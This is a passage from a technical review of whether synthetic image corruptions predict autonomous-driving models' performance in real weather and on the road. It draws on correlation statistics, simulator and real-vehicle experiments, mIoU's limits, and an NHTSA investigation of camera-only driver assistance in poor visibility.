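| Corrupted images | Real images | Correlation | 95% interval | Pairs in the same order |
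|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 | 0.72 to 0.94 | 83% |
| Mean of all 15 | ACDC overall | 0.759 | 0.53 to 0.89 | 77% |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 | 0.40 to 0.84 | 74% |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 | −0.04 to 0.65 | 61% |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 | −0.13 to 0.60 | 59% |

The last two columns are estimates based on the published correlations. They assume roughly normally distributed scores from 26 independent models, the number of combinations of architecture and backbone that the study lists for Cityscapes. The last column shows how often the better of two randomly chosen models on corrupted images is also the better one on real images:

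share of pairs in the same order = 1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

Random guessing would get 50% of the pairs right, so artificial fog and brightness do only slightly better. Their intervals also include zero. The intervals understate the uncertainty, because six of the 26 models are different sizes of SegFormer and probably behave alike.

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that artificial corruptions are a reliable proxy for real ones when comparing models ("relative analysis"), and acknowledge that this fails for some corruptions. The data support that conclusion, but not their broader claim that researchers don't need to go out and photograph bad weather.

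### Why a high correlation does not predict the loss

A correlation doesn't change if every real-weather score is halved or drops by the same number of points. The table shows four invented models and two possible outcomes in real weather.

| Model | Clean | Corrupted | Real weather, outcome 1 | Real weather, outcome 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 76 | 44 | 50 | 20 |
| Q | 78 | 52 | 58 | 24 |
| R | 80 | 60 | 66 | 28 |
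| S | 82 | 68 | 74 | 32 |

In both outcomes, the correlation between corrupted and real scores is 1 and S is the best model. But S retains 90% of its clean accuracy in the first outcome and 39% in the second. A developer who has only the corrupted scores can't tell which outcome to expect.

To convert one score into the other, the developer would have to fit a line to real bad-weather results, which requires the very images that the proxy should replace. The prediction would also be rough. With a correlation of 0.759, the typical error is

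√(1 − 0.759²) = 0.65

times the standard deviation of the real scores. If the models' ACDC scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, the prediction for a new model would typically be off by 6.5 points. The ACDC scores, too, appear only in scatter plots, so readers can't look up the loss for a particular model.

Even for ranking, the correlation of 0.759 may be too optimistic for a developer choosing among similar models. The study covers eight years of progress, and models that differ a lot are easier to rank. If the scores on corrupted images varied only half as much, the same relationship would give a correlation of about 0.50, and 67% of pairs of models would be in the same order.

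General quality could also account for part of the correlation. An old network may do worse than a new one in sunshine, under noise and in snow alike, even if neither is especially robust. A partial correlation removes this effect by holding the clean score constant:

partial r = (r_cr − r_ck · r_rk) / √( (1 − r_ck²)(1 − r_rk²) )

The letters stand for corrupted (c), real (r) and clean (k) scores. If clean scores correlated at 0.8 with both corrupted and real scores, the 0.759 would shrink to 0.33. Agnihotri and colleagues don't report the correlations with clean accuracy, so the size of this effect is unknown, but the brightness result is some evidence that it is small. Brightness changes barely lower the scores of many newer models, so ranking models by their scores under these changes is probably close to ranking them by clean accuracy. The brightness ranking hardly predicts performance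 at night.

ACDC differs from Cityscapes in its streets and camera as well as its weather, and these differences may account for some of the lost accuracy. Scoring the models on clear-weather images from the ACDC camera would separate their effect from that of the weather.

### Looking similar is a poor guide

Artificial snow has the highest correlation with its real counterpart, although Agnihotri and colleagues point out that it looks quite different to a person. Frost also had a higher correlation with real fog than artificial fog did. The researchers suggest that a half-transparent photograph of ice may affect a model much as fog does. Another possible explanation is that harsh corruptions separate robust models from fragile ones better than mild corruptions do. Snow and frost are among the most harmful corruptions on Cityscapes-C, while fog and brightness are among the mildest for SegFormer.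 The difference between frost and fog could also be chance, because their intervals overlap widely.

Correlating every corruption with every real condition would help decide between these explanations. If Gaussian noise predicted performance in real snow as well as artificial snow does, artificial snow's resemblance to real snow would be irrelevant. The study reports only the four pairs in the table.

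The standard brightness corruption correlates poorly with night because it makes images lighter. Darkening the images and adding noise, as Cheng and Li did, would match night more closely. None of the 15 corruptions simulates rain.

Research on image classifiers offers less support for using artificial corruptions as a proxy. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) compared many artificial distortions with several kinds of naturally different photographs. It used effective robustness, a model's accuracy on the changed images beyond what its ordinary accuracy would predict, so that general quality could not inflate the result. Some distortions were more predictive than others, but none correlated highly with all the natural changes. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021)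 likewise found that some selections of corruptions predict natural robustness much better than others, so a correlation found for one list of 15 corruptions may not hold for another.

### Training on corruptions and testing in rendered weather

If corruptions capture something of real weather, training on them should also help a model in bad weather. Lambertenghi and colleagues tried this with the SegFormer model from their Virtual KITTI test. They applied their corruptions at the highest level to the one scene they had not yet used, then trained the model for one pass over these images. They tested it before and after this training on the same highway drive, which Virtual KITTI provides in six rendered conditions. Retained accuracy is relative to the score in normal weather.

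| Condition | IoU before | IoU after | Gain | Retained before | Retained after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.663 | 0.718 | 0.055 | – | – |
| Morning | 0.667 | 0.709 | 0.042 | 101% | 99% |
| Overcast | 0.669 | 0.707 | 0.038 | 101% | 98% |
| Sunset | 0.685 | 0.748 | 0.063 | 103% | 104% |
| Fog | 0.365 | 0.520 | 0.155 | 55% | 72% |
| Rain | 0.385 | 0.650 | 0.265 | 58% | 91% |

The scores before the extra training allow a small check of how well the artificial corruptions predict the effect of rendered weather, because the model and the drive are the same as in the main test. Brightness and contrast changes hardly lowered the score in the main test, and the rendered morning, overcast sky and sunset hardly lowered it either. The agreement is worse for fog. Artificial fog lowered the score by 15% on average over its five levels, but rendered fog lowered it by 45%. Only the strongest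 artificial fog, with an IoU of 0.29, lowered it more than rendered fog did.

The extra training raised the score in every condition, but not all of the gain can be credited to the corruptions, because the model also saw a new scene, which could have helped it on the highway in any weather. The average gain in the four conditions without fog or rain was about 0.05. The gain was 0.10 larger in fog and 0.22 larger in rain, which suggests that the corruptions did help. But a new scene might be more useful in difficult conditions than in easy ones. Training a second copy of the model on clean images of the same scene would settle this, but Lambertenghi and colleagues report no such control.

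The paper's text and table also differ on the score in normal weather after training, with 0.78 in the text and 0.718 in the table. The table is probably right, because 0.78 would mean a gain of 0.12, about twice the gain in any similar condition. If 0.78 were correct, retained accuracy after training would be 67% in fog and 83% in rain, still well above the values before training.

All of this weather is computer-rendered, so the experiment shows transfer from one kind of artificial image to another. Lambertenghi and colleagues caution that the gains may not carry over to real roads.

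### Overlap between training and test

The rules of ImageNet-C discourage training on its corruptions, because a corruption used in training no longer tests unfamiliar conditions. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) showed that training on images that resemble a test corruption can also make it less unfamiliar. They trained image classifiers on overlaid copies of an image, altered by geometric changes such as shifts. The classifiers became much better at handling motion blur, which was absent from their training, because overlaid shifted copies look like blur. Training with colour changes did not produce this improvement.

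To measure the resemblance, they used the features f that a trained network computes for an image x. The effect of a distortion t is the average change it causes in these features:

F(t) = average over images of [ f(t(x)) − f(x) ]

The distance between a training method and a test corruption c is then the distance from the corruption's average effect to the closest of many sampled training distortions a:

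distance = minimum over a of ‖ F(a) − average F(c) ‖

The minimum distance matters because a network can learn from rare examples. When Mintun and colleagues mixed impulse noise into the training images, the error under impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the images were noisy. Across 512 training methods, those with a smaller minimum distance tended to have a lower error. The rank correlation was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions, but not for brightness.

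They then built a new benchmark from ten corruptions that were as different as possible from those in ImageNet-C but equally hard for an ordinarily trained classifier. The table shows the classification error in percent. AutoAugment applies automatically chosen image changes, AugMix overlays altered copies of the image, Patch Gaussian adds noise in square patches, and DeepAugment distorts images by passing them through an altered network.

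| Training | Error, ImageNet-C | Error, new corruptions | Improvement, ImageNet-C | Improvement, new corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1 | 57.7 | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 |

On ImageNet-C, Patch Gaussian and AugMix score equally well. On the new corruptions, Patch Gaussian loses almost all of its advantage, while AugMix keeps more than half. Five other robust models that don't rely mainly on data augmentation showed no consistent rise in error, so the new corruptions are not simply harder.

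*Gradient-Free Adversarial Training Against Image Corruption for Learning-based Steering* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) describes a network trained to predict steering angles from images with nine basic distortions, including blur, noise and changes to single colour channels. It reports improvements of up to 77% on "unseen" corruptions. These included motion blur and zoom blur, which resemble the Gaussian blur used in training. They also included snow, frost and fog. Improvement on these is more impressive, but Shen and colleagues chose the basic distortions partly because combinations of them can imitate such effects.

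In the Virtual KITTI experiment, the training corruptions appear to have included artificial fog, so the model had probably been trained on images somewhat like the rendered fog. They included no artificial rain, yet the score rose most in rain. The whole gain is therefore unlikely to come from the test weather resembling a single named corruption.

Mintun and colleagues recommend splitting corruptions into training, validation and test sets, as researchers already do with images. Corruptions in different sets should be dissimilar, so putting Gaussian blur in one set and defocus blur in another would not be a proper split.

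Large training collections make such a split harder. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION, a huge collection of web images, and easily found photographs with noise, blur, bad weather and compression errors like those in ImageNet-C. Models trained on such data may do well on ImageNet-C because they have seen similar images. Li and colleagues therefore designed six highly artificial distortions, such as mosaics of small pictures and images cut into bent vertical lines. On a standard measure of distance between image collections, the new distortions were about 70 from LAION, while ImageNet-C was about 40. The 58 models they tested also differed much more in accuracy on the new distortions than on ImageNet-C.

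Lower accuracy alone doesn't prove that a distortion is unfamiliar. Li and colleagues set the highest distortion level so that either people or a standard vision transformer could only guess, which would make the test hard for almost any model. They also tested image classification, not driving. But their argument applies to segmentation models with a backbone such as CLIP, because its training images may have included plenty of fog and snow. If so, a good score in fog still shows that the model can handle similar fog, but it is weaker evidence of how the model handles conditions that are rare in web photographs, such as mud on a windscreen camera.

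A corruption test can measure how a model handles unfamiliar conditions or predict how it will perform in rain, but these uses conflict. The first needs strange distortions, and the second needs distortions that affect the model as rain does. Bent vertical lines may suit the first use, but there is no evidence that they predict performance in rain.

### Evidence from real roads

Pairs of real recordings with and without bad weather would be better evidence than either kind of distortion, but newer driving datasets don't always provide them. For *DRIVE-C*, Aher (2026) recorded ten clips of about four seconds each in Michigan, then applied 12 artificial corruptions at five levels to produce 600 corrupted clips. The corruptions include glare, rain and a partly blocked lens, which are missing from the standard 15. All the original clips show sunny or cloudy weather and have no segmentation labels.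 The dataset can show whether a model's output changes under a corruption, but not whether the output was correct or whether the corruption resembles real weather.

Three of the clips do show real darkness. Aher tested a model that rates the health of the camera image from 0 to 1. Its average rating was 0.38 for clean clips and 0.28 for corrupted ones, but two clean night clips received only 0.15 and 0.18. The model wrongly identified their darkness as vignetting, a camera fault that darkens the image towards its edges. Its ratings also did not fall as artificial sensor noise grew stronger.

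The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) investigates Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver assistance system that relies on cameras alone. The agency identified nine crashes in reduced visibility, one of them fatal. In the crashes it reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. In additional crashes that the agency found in Tesla's responses, the system also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla concluded that a later update to how the system detects poor visibility might have affected three of the nine crashes.

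In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which is a more detailed stage of investigation, not a finding that the system is defective. The nine crashes can't be turned into a crash rate because the distance driven in poor visibility is unknown, and NHTSA believes that limits in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting. The records don't show whether segmentation errors were involved.

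The regulator names glare, fog and airborne dust, which suggests that these conditions deserve testing. The 15 standard corruptions include neither glare nor dust, and in the comparison of segmentation models, performance in artificial fog correlated only weakly with performance in real fog. In July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) for the greatest distance at which its system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, along with measures such as visibility range. It also asked how long the system takes to recognise poor visibility and alert the driver. An mIoU averaged over corrupted images doesn't measure either the distance or the delay.

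## Does a lower segmentation score mean worse driving?

A segmentation score only weakly predicts how well a car drives. Corruptions that cause large errors on stored images often cause errors on the road too, but a car can crash under a corruption that barely lowers mIoU and drive safely under one that lowers it a lot. Most of the evidence comes from networks that steer directly from the camera image, because few researchers have tested how a segmentation-based system drives on corrupted images.

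### Driving in two simulators

In the other half of their 2025 study, Lambertenghi and colleagues applied the corruptions to the camera images of DAVE-2, a small convolutional network that predicts steering and throttle from each image. They trained it on human driving in two simulators, Udacity and one for Donkey Car, a 1:16-scale radio-controlled car. For each corruption, the network drove ten roads at each of five intensity levels, or 50 drives per simulator. A drive failed if the car left its lane or did not finish within 200 seconds.

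The table shows a selection of the results beside SegFormer's mean mIoU on Virtual KITTI.

| Corruption | mIoU, SegFormer | Successful drives, Udacity | Successful drives, Donkey Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 100% | 100% |
| Impulse noise | 0.41 | 96% | 100% |
| Blending of regions | 0.41 | 54% | 90% |
| Poisson noise | 0.50 | 100% | 98% |
| False colour | 0.50 | 24% | 82% |
| Phase scrambling | 0.50 | 56% | 46% |
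| Snow | 0.64 | 30% | 96% |
| Splatter | 0.65 | 58% | 66% |
| More saturation | 0.65 | 68% | 46% |
| Contrast | 0.66 | 90% | 52% |
| Zigzags | 0.66 | 100% | 100% |

Across the 31 corruptions used in both tests, the correlation between mIoU and successful drives is 0.09 for Udacity and −0.15 for Donkey Car, neither clearly different from zero. Impulse noise, for example, cut mIoU by 38% but rarely kept DAVE-2 from finishing a drive. Snow barely changed the segmentation, yet the car left its lane in 35 of 50 Udacity drives.

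DAVE-2 doesn't use segmentation, so this doesn't show that segmentation is irrelevant to driving. The task, the network, the training and the images all differ between the two tests. Success rates in the two simulators also have a correlation of only 0.30 with each other, even though the network design and the corruptions are the same. Lambertenghi and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from the car physics, since Udacity simulates wheel friction and Donkey Car uses a simpler model of motion.

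The success rate also doesn't measure how the car drove. Under Poisson noise, all 50 drives in Udacity succeeded, but the car drove about twice as fast, averaging 50 seconds per drive instead of 97. Impulse noise raised the average to 130 seconds and made the car weave more. In Donkey Car, all 27 failures under increased saturation were timeouts, which suggests a problem with the throttle rather than the steering.

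The most harmful distortion in Udacity was shifting the image, which the segmentation test left out. Only 20% of drives succeeded with a shifted image. DAVE-2 has to estimate the car's position in the lane from the image, so shifting the view probably has the same effect as moving the car to the wrong place.

In simulated weather, the segmentation and driving results agree better. Fog and rain reduced SegFormer's score by more than 40%. One version of DAVE-2 completed 64% of a new set of roads in normal weather, but only 14% in fog and 42% in rain. After further training on distorted images from other roads, it completed 57% in fog and 78% in rain. But two weather conditions are too few to establish a relationship between segmentation scores and driving.

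The largest gain reported in that experiment probably contains a misprint. The paper gives a rise from 5% to 85% under a dark, overcast sky, but lists only seven failures before the extra training. The other percentages fit a total of 14 roads, so the 5% should probably be 50%.

### Testing the same model both ways

A fairer comparison gives one model both a component-level and a system-level test. Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021), in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, did this with networks that predict steering angles. Their component-level test measures the average error on a sequence of stored images:

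mean absolute error = average over images of | predicted angle − reference angle |

In the system-level test, the network steers a simulated car, and the simulator records how far the car strays from the centre of its lane.

In an earlier version of the study, the car strayed too far in 87% of the scenarios, and in many of these the average error was below the limit of 2.5 degrees. When the average error was above the limit, the two tests mostly agreed. Haq and colleagues attribute the missed failures to small errors that add up. A car travelling at 20 metres per second with its heading 1 degree off moves 0.35 metres sideways every second, or about a metre in three seconds. If the error switches between left and right from frame to frame, the car stays close to its path, even though the mean absolute error is the same.

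Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2023), in *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems*, repeated the comparison and found much better agreement. They argued that averaging over a whole drive hides the large errors just before a failure. If a network is 0.5 degrees off for 57 seconds and 10 degrees off for the last three seconds before a crash, its average error is about 1 degree, well below the limit. Stocco and colleagues therefore looked only at the images just before each failure. In the original study, the reference angle came from an autopilot that drove a different path, so they took it from the most similar labelled image instead. With these changes, large component-level errors accompanied most failures, in a simulator and on a radio-controlled car.

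This result shows that errors on single images can explain a crash. It is less useful for predicting one, because a developer has to drive the car first to learn which images precede the crash.

Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) made the comparison in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, using a full-size Volkswagen Passat on a public street without lane markings. A network similar to DAVE-2 steered the car past parked vehicles at 20 km/h. They first measured how much each corruption changed the steering on a recorded drive. They then applied the corruptions to the live camera images, starting at the highest level and moving down one level after each failure.

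The rank correlation between steering error on the recording and failure on the road was 0.56, with a 95% interval from 0.46 to 0.64. Error on the recording therefore helped predict failure but was far from sufficient. JPEG compression had a mean squared steering error of 0.35, compared with 2.66 for the worst corruption, yet the car oversteered and failed at levels 3 to 5. Artificial raindrops had a larger error of 0.80, but the car finished the route even at the highest level.

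The researchers also report that none of the five worst combinations of corruption and level on the recording were among the five worst on the road. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they seem to have driven each combination only once and more than 30 failed, so any choice of the five worst on the road is an arbitrary pick among ties.

Some simulator results also hold on the street. Splatter and black rectangles caused failures there, and in both simulators they lowered success more than Gaussian or impulse noise did. For SegFormer, the noise does more harm than the splatter and rectangles. The order may differ because steering depends on a few edges in one part of the image, which a patch can hide completely. By contrast, even the highest level of snow did not stop the real car, so snow's effect in Udacity may be specific to that simulator or to the network trained there.

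The researchers also fine-tuned the steering network on distorted copies of its training images and tested it on real drives with mud or water drops on the windscreen, sun glare or a wet road. The original network completed one of 12 runs, while the fine-tuned network completed all 12. Unlike the extra training on Virtual KITTI, the fine-tuning added no new scenes, so new scenery can't explain the gain. However, the training and test drives used the same street.

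### Segmentation inside a driving system

None of these networks produces a segmentation. *CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017), the paper that introduced the CARLA driving simulator, describes a system that does. A network labels each pixel as road, pavement, lane marking, moving object or other static object. The system uses these labels to mark obstacles, a planner chooses a manoeuvre by fixed rules, and a controller sets the steering, throttle and brake. The planner depends entirely on the scene layout from the perception software, so it would not brake for a pedestrian who is missing from the labels.

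In *Label Efficient Visual Abstractions for Autonomous Driving*, Behl, Chitta and colleagues (2020) tested which parts of a segmentation a driving system needs. They trained a second network to drive in CARLA from label maps instead of camera images. A drive succeeded if the car reached its destination in time without a collision.

With perfect label maps from the simulator, driving improved slightly when the 14 classes were reduced to six (road, lane marking, vehicle, pedestrian, green light and red light). Relabelling lane markings as road then cut the success rate from 67% to 29%, although every other label was still perfect. Cityscapes counts lane markings as part of the road, so this error would not change its mIoU.

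Coarse outlines did much less harm. When Behl and colleagues replaced the exact shapes of vehicles, pedestrians and traffic lights with rectangles from an object detector, the car drove about as well overall. Such rectangles lower mIoU, because a pedestrian who fills half of one has an IoU of at most 50%, but the driving network mainly needed input showing that a pedestrian was there and roughly where.

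These experiments don't test corruptions. Behl and colleagues also trained a new driving network for each type of label map, so it could adapt to rectangles or missing classes. A corruption changes the labels after training, when the driving network can no longer adapt, which could do more harm. A direct test would run a fixed system of this kind on images with noise, snow and splatter, and record both mIoU and collisions.

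### How mIoU can hide a missed pedestrian

The number of pixels an object covers falls with the square of its distance. Suppose a pedestrian 10 metres away covers 25,000 pixels. At 50 metres, the same person covers 1,000. If an image shows one pedestrian at 10 metres and five at 50 metres, and the model finds only the near one, the pedestrian IoU is

25,000 / (25,000 + 5 · 1,000) = 83%

Missing the five distant pedestrians lowers mIoU by only about 0.9 points, because the score is an average over 19 classes. At 50 km/h, the car reaches the near pedestrian in 0.7 seconds and the distant ones in 3.6 seconds, so the model has missed the five people the car still has the most time to brake for.

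Harmless errors can lower the score far more. A model that labels every wall and fence as building loses more than 10 points of mIoU, but a planner using its output would still avoid those areas. mIoU can even rise while an important class gets worse. In one comparison in *Reinforced Wasserstein Training for Severity-Aware Semantic Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (2020), a different training method raised a network's mIoU from 69.6 to 71.2 but lowered its IoU for signs from 25.1 to 21.5.

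The score also ignores the order of the images. Suppose a model misses a pedestrian in 30 of 300 video frames, recorded at 30 frames per second. If the misses are spread out, the planner gets the correct label again a fraction of a second later, but if they are consecutive, a car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres while the model misses the pedestrian. IoU is the same in both cases if the number of missed pixels is the same.

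The Passat study includes an example of unstable detections. Its second driving system finds obstacles with LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses, and passes them to a separate planner. Randomly thinning the LiDAR points removed 26% of the detections on average, yet the car finished the route at the highest level of thinning. Noise on the points on individual objects removed only 6%, but the runs ended in collisions at all three noise levels. The researchers saw vehicles briefly disappear and reappear between frames, which may have kept the planner from settling on a stable path. A planner that uses segmentation labels could have the same problem.

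### Distortions that move over time

Most corruption software treats each frame separately. Leonhard and colleagues have extended PerturbationDrive with distortions that continue from one frame to the next. The rain, smoke, birds and glare come from videos filmed against a green screen. The software makes the green transparent and lays successive video frames over the camera images. For drops and snowflakes on the lens, it tracks the position, size and speed of each particle.

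Whether a corruption persists from frame to frame matters more in a driving test than in a test on stored images. At 20 frames per second, a water drop that covers the edge of the lane for two seconds can push the steering the same way for 40 frames. Noise that changes with each frame may push the steering left in one frame and right in the next, so the errors partly cancel. This may be one reason impulse noise caused so few failures. Comparing a drive with new noise in each frame to a drive with the same noise in every frame would test this explanation.

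The software can also search for dangerous combinations of road and distortion, using an evolutionary algorithm that runs a set of simulated drives, keeps the most promising ones, and varies them to create the next set. Among other things, it searches for drives in which the car strays far from the centre of its lane. The algorithm represents the type of distortion by a number, so it works best if neighbouring numbers stand for similarly harmful distortions.

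Leonhard and colleagues therefore ranked 49 distortions by how much they degraded DAVE-2's driving. They used 2,450 simulated scenarios (49 distortions at five levels on ten roads) in Udacity and Donkey Car. The paper doesn't include the ranking. Using a single ranking for both simulators is also questionable, because the earlier success rates agreed only weakly. The search would need a new ranking for a segmentation model.

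### Errors in describing the scene

Some newer driving systems use vision-language models, which take images as input and answer in words. Cheng and Li tested three such models, CLIP, SigLIP and Qwen2-VL, on the same darkened, blurred and partly covered Cityscapes images they used to test their segmentation networks. They measured how often each model named objects that were not there, how often it left out at least one safety-critical object, and how often it misjudged whether it was safe to proceed.

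The table shows some of the results in percent.

| Images | mIoU, DeepLabv3+ | Invented objects, CLIP | Critical omission, CLIP | Wrong safety judgement, CLIP | Critical omission, Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 77 | 17 | 94 | 58 | 72 |
| Low light, level 1 | 73 | 17 | 94 | 60 | 74 |
| Low light, level 3 | 26 | 22 | 94 | 78 | 70 |
| Motion blur, level 2 | 59 | 25 | 100 | 24 | 76 |
| Motion blur, level 3 | 43 | 23 | 96 | 36 | 86 |
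| Rectangle, level 3 | 41 | 12 | 84 | 32 | 78 |

Cheng and Li conclude that moderate losses in segmentation can accompany severe failures in describing the scene, but most of those failures also occurred on clean images. CLIP left out a critical object in 94% of clean images and SigLIP in 92%. Both models choose a limited number of object names from a list, and leaving out a single critical object counts as a failure, so they almost always fail on a busy street.

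The safety judgements are even harder to interpret. CLIP's error rate rose in strong darkness but fell under blur, which probably doesn't mean that it understood blurred images better. Qwen2-VL had a 100% error rate on clean images, but Cheng and Li counted unclear answers as errors, and only 4% of its answers contained a clear decision.

The omission rates are all multiples of 2%, which suggests about 50 images per condition. With so few images, the increase in Qwen2-VL's omissions from 72% to 86% could partly be chance. The language models also received the distorted photographs, not the segmentation. The study therefore shows that mIoU poorly predicts a separate model's answers, but not that segmentation errors caused the wrong descriptions.

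*RoboDriveVLM* (2025) measures something closer to driving, the path a vision-language model plans for the next three seconds. The average error was 0.39 metres on clean images and 0.40 at the middle level of darkness, but 0.91 at the hardest level. The collision rate stayed at 0.14% until the hardest level, where it rose to 0.46%.
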